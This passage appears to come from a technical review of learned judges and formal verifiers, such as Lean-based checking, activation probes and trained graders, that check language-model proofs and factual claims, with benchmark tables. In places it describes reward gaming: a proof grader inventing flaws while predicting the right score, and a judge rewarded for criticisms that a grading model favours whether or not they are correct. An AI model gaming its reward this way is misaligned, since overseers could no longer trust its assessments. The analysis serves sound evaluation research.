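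FaithSieve has a language model split the proof into small steps, recording what each one assumes and what it should establish. The model then rates how suspicious each step looks. Because Lean checks take a lot of computation, the system checks only about a third of the steps further. For each of these, it writes the step's claim in Lean, checks that the translation is faithful, and tries to prove either the claim or its negation. A simpler program handles plain arithmetic. If Lean finds neither a proof nor a refutation in time, the result counts as inconclusive.

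In one example, a proof required writing *X*² + 7 as a sum of four squares and used the equation *X*² + 7 = (*X*² + 2)² + (−1)² + (−1)² + (−1)². At *X* = 1, the left side is 8 and the right side is 12. Lean proved the identity false, and FaithSieve traced the mistake back to the original step.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on GPT-4o's proofs for 350 olympiad problems and 200 university problems. Mathematics PhD students had marked the first mistake, if any, in each proof. The table shows how often each method identified the exact step where that mistake occurred or correctly found no mistake.

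| Method | Olympiad | University |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with FaithSieve | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 53.7% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with FaithSieve | 74.0% | 69.5% |

With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve helped mainly by reducing the number of correct proofs marked as flawed. On the olympiad problems, GPT-5.4 alone marked 33 of the 153 correct proofs as flawed, compared with 14 with FaithSieve. It accepted 8 of the 197 flawed proofs in both cases. On the university problems, the number of correct proofs marked as flawed fell from 22 to 9 with FaithSieve, but the number of flawed proofs accepted rose from 4 to 6.

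Formal checking accounted for only part of the improvement. With the small steps kept but Lean and the arithmetic checker removed, GPT-5.4 scored 73.4% on the olympiad problems and Qwen scored 71.1%. Most of GPT-5.4's gain therefore depended on the formal evidence, while most of Qwen's came from reading the proof in smaller pieces. Splitting a proof can also introduce errors. In a review of 50 proofs, it preserved the location of the first mistake, or the lack of one, in only 43.

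FaithSieve used about 137 times as many tokens per problem as GPT-5.4 alone. To find out whether the extra computation alone explained the gain, the researchers gave Qwen a similar amount of computation for ordinary judging on 200 shorter reasoning problems. A single verdict was right 51.6% of the time on average, and a vote among 241 verdicts was right 51.0% of the time. All 241 verdicts were identical on 90 of the problems, so voting could not have corrected mistakes there. A debate in which challengers and defenders argued about each suspected error reached 55.5% accuracy, compared with 61.0% for FaithSieve.

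An error in the paper illustrates what formal evidence adds. A proof concluded that *a* = 4/3 from the equations 12*a* − 2*b* = 20 and 9*a* + *b* = 14, and Lean showed that this was wrong. The paper then states that the correct value is 4/5, but adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30*a* = 48, so *a* = 8/5. Lean's refutation is still valid because it established only that *a* is not 4/3 and did not depend on the paper's explanation.

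### The judge inside the verifier

Both systems need a learned judge to decide whether a Lean statement matches the original claim. When Wang and colleagues relaxed this check, too much of Lean's evidence concerned the wrong statement, and GPT-5.4's score on the olympiad problems fell from 81.4% to 70.9%, slightly below its score without any help.

The check still misses many bad translations. Two experts reviewed 135 statements and found 115 faithful and 20 unfaithful. The judge had accepted 105 of the faithful ones, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. Some of those 13 had extra assumptions, and others were trivial or weaker than the original claim. Only 11% of the statements it accepted were unfaithful, mostly because few were unfaithful to begin with.

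The judge in JURY-RL has a similar weakness. About a fifth of the translations it approved from two outside collections were unfaithful. Its mistakes matter more than those of a judge that only reviews rejected answers, because the rest of the system can't distinguish a proof of the wrong statement from a proof of the right one.

People can replace a learned judge when there are only a few formal statements to check, but an automatic retrieval pipeline always needs one to read its documents.

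## Learned judges trained on verifier labels

Searching the web or proving a theorem takes too long to do for everything a model writes, and both methods leave many claims undecided. A developer can instead run a verifier once over a large set of examples and train a model to predict its labels. The developer can then use this trained judge in place of the verifier to save time, or to label claims that the verifier can't.

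A judge trained on verifier labels learns what the verifier accepts, which isn't always what is true. As with rewards, random errors do fairly little harm. With such errors, the verifier accepts a claim with probability *a* + *Jp*, where *p* is the probability that the claim is correct given the judge's input, and *a* and *J* are again the verifier's false positive rate and Youden's index. If *J* is positive, a judge that learns these probabilities exactly will rank claims in the right order, even if many of its training labels were wrong.

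Systematic errors in the verifier's labels are worse than random ones because the judge can learn them. If a pipeline marks obscure claims as unsupported for lack of evidence, the judge learns to reject obscure claims, including true ones. Developers also tend to drop claims the verifier couldn't decide, so the judge isn't trained on the claims where it would be most useful. Testing the judge against the verifier won't reveal either problem.

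### One model in place of a pipeline

VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches for a typical response with 14 sentences and 23 claims. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,900 responses that VeriScore had labelled. The trained model still needs a search for each sentence, but it reads the whole response along with the search results and writes out the claims and their labels in one pass.

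The average time per response fell from 104 seconds to 23, a factor of 4.5. The paper reports a factor of 6.6, perhaps because that figure is the average of the speedups for individual responses.

The new model reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label, gave another 17.6% the opposite label, and missed 15%, so the two systems agreed on about 79% of the claims that both extracted. The correlation between their scores was 0.80 for single responses and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 language models. Individual mistakes partly cancel out in an average, so the model is better at comparing language models than at labelling single claims.

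These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, which also makes mistakes. One response contained the claim that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can cause sudden rainstorms. VeriScore wrongly extracted this as a claim that navigating a rainforest can cause them, and marked it unsupported. The new model extracted the claim correctly and marked it supported, which counts as a disagreement. The paper's first author also reviewed 401 claims extracted from 21 responses and found that the model had invented none of them but had missed claims in 29% of the responses.

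### Judging from memory

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge that scores claims without search. They sampled eight answers per question from a base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and trained the judge on those that Wikipedia supported or refuted, dropping any without enough evidence. During reinforcement learning, the reward combined the judge's scores with a checklist of verified facts that a good answer should include. Computing this reward took 2.0 seconds per response, compared with 10.6 for FActScore.

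The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. Precision and recall are from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Recall measures whether a response contains enough supported claims.

| Reward | FActScore | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8% | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| Judge alone | 69.6% | 0.724 | 0.369 |
| Judge and checklist | 61.2% | 0.552 | 0.681 |

When the judge was the only reward, the model became more accurate largely by making fewer supported claims. The checklist prevented this but somewhat reduced precision. All these scores come from Wikipedia, so they don't measure how the judge treats claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

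### Probes on a model's activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability. Running it adds almost no computation while the model generates text.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each name, date or citation as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. They counted the last two groups as invented, so a real person with no trace on the web would get the same label as a fictional one.

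The probes were measured by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen invented item higher than a randomly chosen supported one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-3.3-70B, the table compares two kinds of probe with semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it answers repeatedly. The stronger probe also makes small adjustments to the model.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Stronger probe |
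|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The mathematics result is the best evidence of transfer, because the researchers trained the probes only on factual text. The probes' advantage was less clear on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where the simple probe scored 0.845 on mathematics and semantic entropy scored 0.852.

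The results on long answers are harder to interpret because the labels contain errors. In a test with planted mistakes, the labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. If it made random errors at these rates on equal numbers of real and invented items, 83.6% of its "invented" labels and 81.3% of its "supported" labels would be correct. A perfect detector scored against these labels would have an AUC of 0.82, the average of those two figures, and other mixes of items don't raise this noticeably.

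The stronger probe scored 0.90, which is better than a perfect detector could do under those assumptions. Either the labels are more accurate on ordinary answers than on planted mistakes, or the probe has learned to predict some of the labelling system's errors, and both are plausible. The labels may be more accurate on ordinary answers because a model's own made-up claims are easier to catch than a small change to a Wikipedia passage.

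The probes also have practical limits. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported items, the best probes caught about 70% of invented items in long answers. Using probes to make a model decline doubtful questions meaningfully reduced its errors, but also removed about half of its correct answers. A false statement that connects two real people may contain no invented name for the probes to flag.

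*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used similar probes as training rewards. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web to label claims by Gemma 3 12B and to grade attempts at correcting them, and the probes learned to predict these labels and grades. The researchers then trained Gemma to retract or correct doubtful claims. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini throughout. The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so that training couldn't raise the rewards merely by changing Gemma's activations.

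The full system produced 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 percentage points of this came from Gemma making fewer mistakes in the first place. Another 13 points came from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting them while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Gemma made about as many claims as before when the corrections stayed outside its answers, so the 10 points didn't come from shorter or vaguer answers. However, Gemini graded the final results with the same prompts and tools it had used to produce the training labels, so any Gemini mistake the probes had learned would have counted as an improvement.

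### Labels from formal tools

Formal tools can label individual steps of an argument. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes FoVer, which uses the logic solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle to label 40,000 steps, half as correct and half as incorrect.

For example, suppose the premises are "if *A* then *B*", "if *B* then *C*", and *A*. A model's solution correctly derives *B*, then concludes *C* from *B* and "if *A* then *B*". Z3 searches for a case where the stated reasons are true but the conclusion is false, and finds one where *B* is true and *C* is false. It marks the step incorrect, even though *C* follows from the original premises.

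Kamoi and colleagues trained judges on these formal examples and tested them on reasoning in ordinary language. In most tests, a judge picked one of seven answers, and the researchers counted how often the chosen answer was correct. For ProcessBench, in which people have marked the wrong steps in mathematics solutions, the table gives AUC as a percentage.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Trained | Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | Trained |
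|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Exam questions outside mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| Schedules, tracking objects and sorting | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
| ProcessBench | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |

The judges became much better at spotting wrong steps, but this usually made only a small difference to which answers they picked. Kamoi and colleagues also compared FoVer's Qwen judge with one trained on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematics solutions. FoVer's judge did better on sentence implication (58.4 against 56.4) and the schedules group (70.7 against 67.1), but worse on exam questions (60.4 against 62.0). The comparison left out mathematics, and the other judge started from a version of Qwen specialised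 in mathematics, so the labels may not explain the differences.

A judge can also learn a formal tool's strictness. In one solution, the answer had to be a whole number between 4.2 and 5.444…, and the upper limit was rounded to 5.44. The rounding can't affect the answer, but training lowered the Llama judge's score for that step from 1.00 to 0.68.

Some later projects translated the formal examples into ordinary language before training. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) takes its labels from a formal planning language and uses templates to turn the examples into sentences. Because the resulting text is stilted, the data worked best when mixed with other training data.

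*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) avoids templates by having a Claude model write each proof step in both words and Lean, without seeing Lean's error messages. Steps before the first one that Lean rejects count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. Lean can reject a sound step because of a coding mistake, so a second model decides whether the mathematics was at fault. The judge trains only on the version written in words. The dataset contains 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps.

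In an audit before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 read 99 of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 labelled correct but found nothing wrong with 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that were mostly coding mistakes. In each of the two largest kinds that remained, Opus 5 had judged 13 of 30 rejected steps sound. Although Lean did the checking, the "incorrect" labels are therefore much less reliable than the "correct" ones.

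The next table compares versions of Qwen3-4B trained for the same number of steps. Each row has its own accuracy measure, and higher is better.

| Test | Untrained | Human labels (PRM800K) | Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
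| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |

LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same pipeline as the training data, so a judge can score well on it by learning the pipeline's labeling patterns. One of the benchmark's proofs ends by defining *S* as a sum, before reaching its conclusion. The pipeline labels that last step incorrect, although a definition like this can't be false. A mathematician would probably call the proof incomplete.

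IMO-GradingBench is more informative because people graded its olympiad proofs. The Lean-trained judge scored 66.4, a modest improvement over the 50 expected from guessing. When it chose among 16 proofs of the same problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. Simply prompting a leading commercial model would give much better verdicts, for anyone who can afford one.

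Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that their judge did poorly on ProcessBench because it treats every unjustified step as an error, while ProcessBench excuses harmless gaps. They haven't tested this. They also didn't train a judge on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so the gains may come from practising on full proofs more than from Lean's labels.

### Grading proofs without a formal verifier

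In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started from scores that mathematicians gave to written proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with fatal errors. A grader learned to list a proof's flaws and predict the expert's score, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between the predicted score and the expert's.

A grader can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore had experts rate the grader's criticisms and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those ratings. Multiplying the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the grader's criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. Both quality figures come from the meta-verifier, so experts might have found a smaller improvement.

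The model that writes the proofs also assesses them. Its reward is 0.76 times the grader's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a rating of the self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the self-assessment describes the flaws accurately, and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect.

In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs without human help. The grader analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a flaw. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the harshest analyses, and a score of 1 if no analysis found a genuine flaw. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every analysis misses the same flaw, the proof gets a 1 and the next grader learns to accept it.

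The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked its answers in both contests. These results show that a useful judge of proofs can be trained without a formal verifier, at least at this level.

Several projects in 2026 also use learned judges for written proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini that writes, checks and revises proofs and has extended the approach from olympiad problems to research mathematics. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take training labels from agreement among several language models, with human audits. This needs less expert time, but the models may share mistakes. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a language model compares a judge's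 criticisms with experts' notes on the same proof. The developers use the same instructions for rewards and for the final test, so a judge that learned to write criticisms that model scores highly, whether or not they are correct, could also do well on the test.

### A test for transfer

To find out whether a judge has learned something more general than how its verifier labels claims, researchers would need to test it on claims the verifier can't settle. For Lean, these could be informal proofs in areas of mathematics that nobody has formalized, and for retrieval, facts recorded only in archives, such as in a lighthouse keeper's diary. More than one expert should label each claim without seeing the judge's verdict, because specialists working alone often miss errors.

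Researchers who train a judge on verifier labels should compare it with the same model before that training, and with a version trained on the same examples but labeled by people or another language model. Without these comparisons, a good score might only show that the original model was already capable. They should report false positives (false claims the judge accepts) separately and test enough false claims to measure them. Even if the judge rejects every false claim, the test needs at least 59 such claims to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 5%.

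None of these judges has passed such a test. The table shows the most independent test of each.

| Judge trained by | Most independent test | Source of the test labels | Could the verifier have labelled these claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajendhran and colleagues | 401 claims from responses | The first author | Yes |
| Prasad and colleagues | Long factual answers | The same Gemini grader | Yes |
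| Obeso and colleagues | Mathematics problems | Reference answers | Not designed to |
| Kamoi and colleagues | Steps in mathematics solutions | People | Only after translation |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Olympiad proofs | People | Only after translation |

The last three are partial tests of transfer, because the questions differ from the training data and the labels come from a different source. But they all use mathematics with known answers or solutions, which can be checked in other ways.

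Judging research-level work seems much harder. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) compares AI grading of such work with human evaluation. A specially designed grading procedure raised agreement about the code in the answers from 54.2% to only 63.3%.
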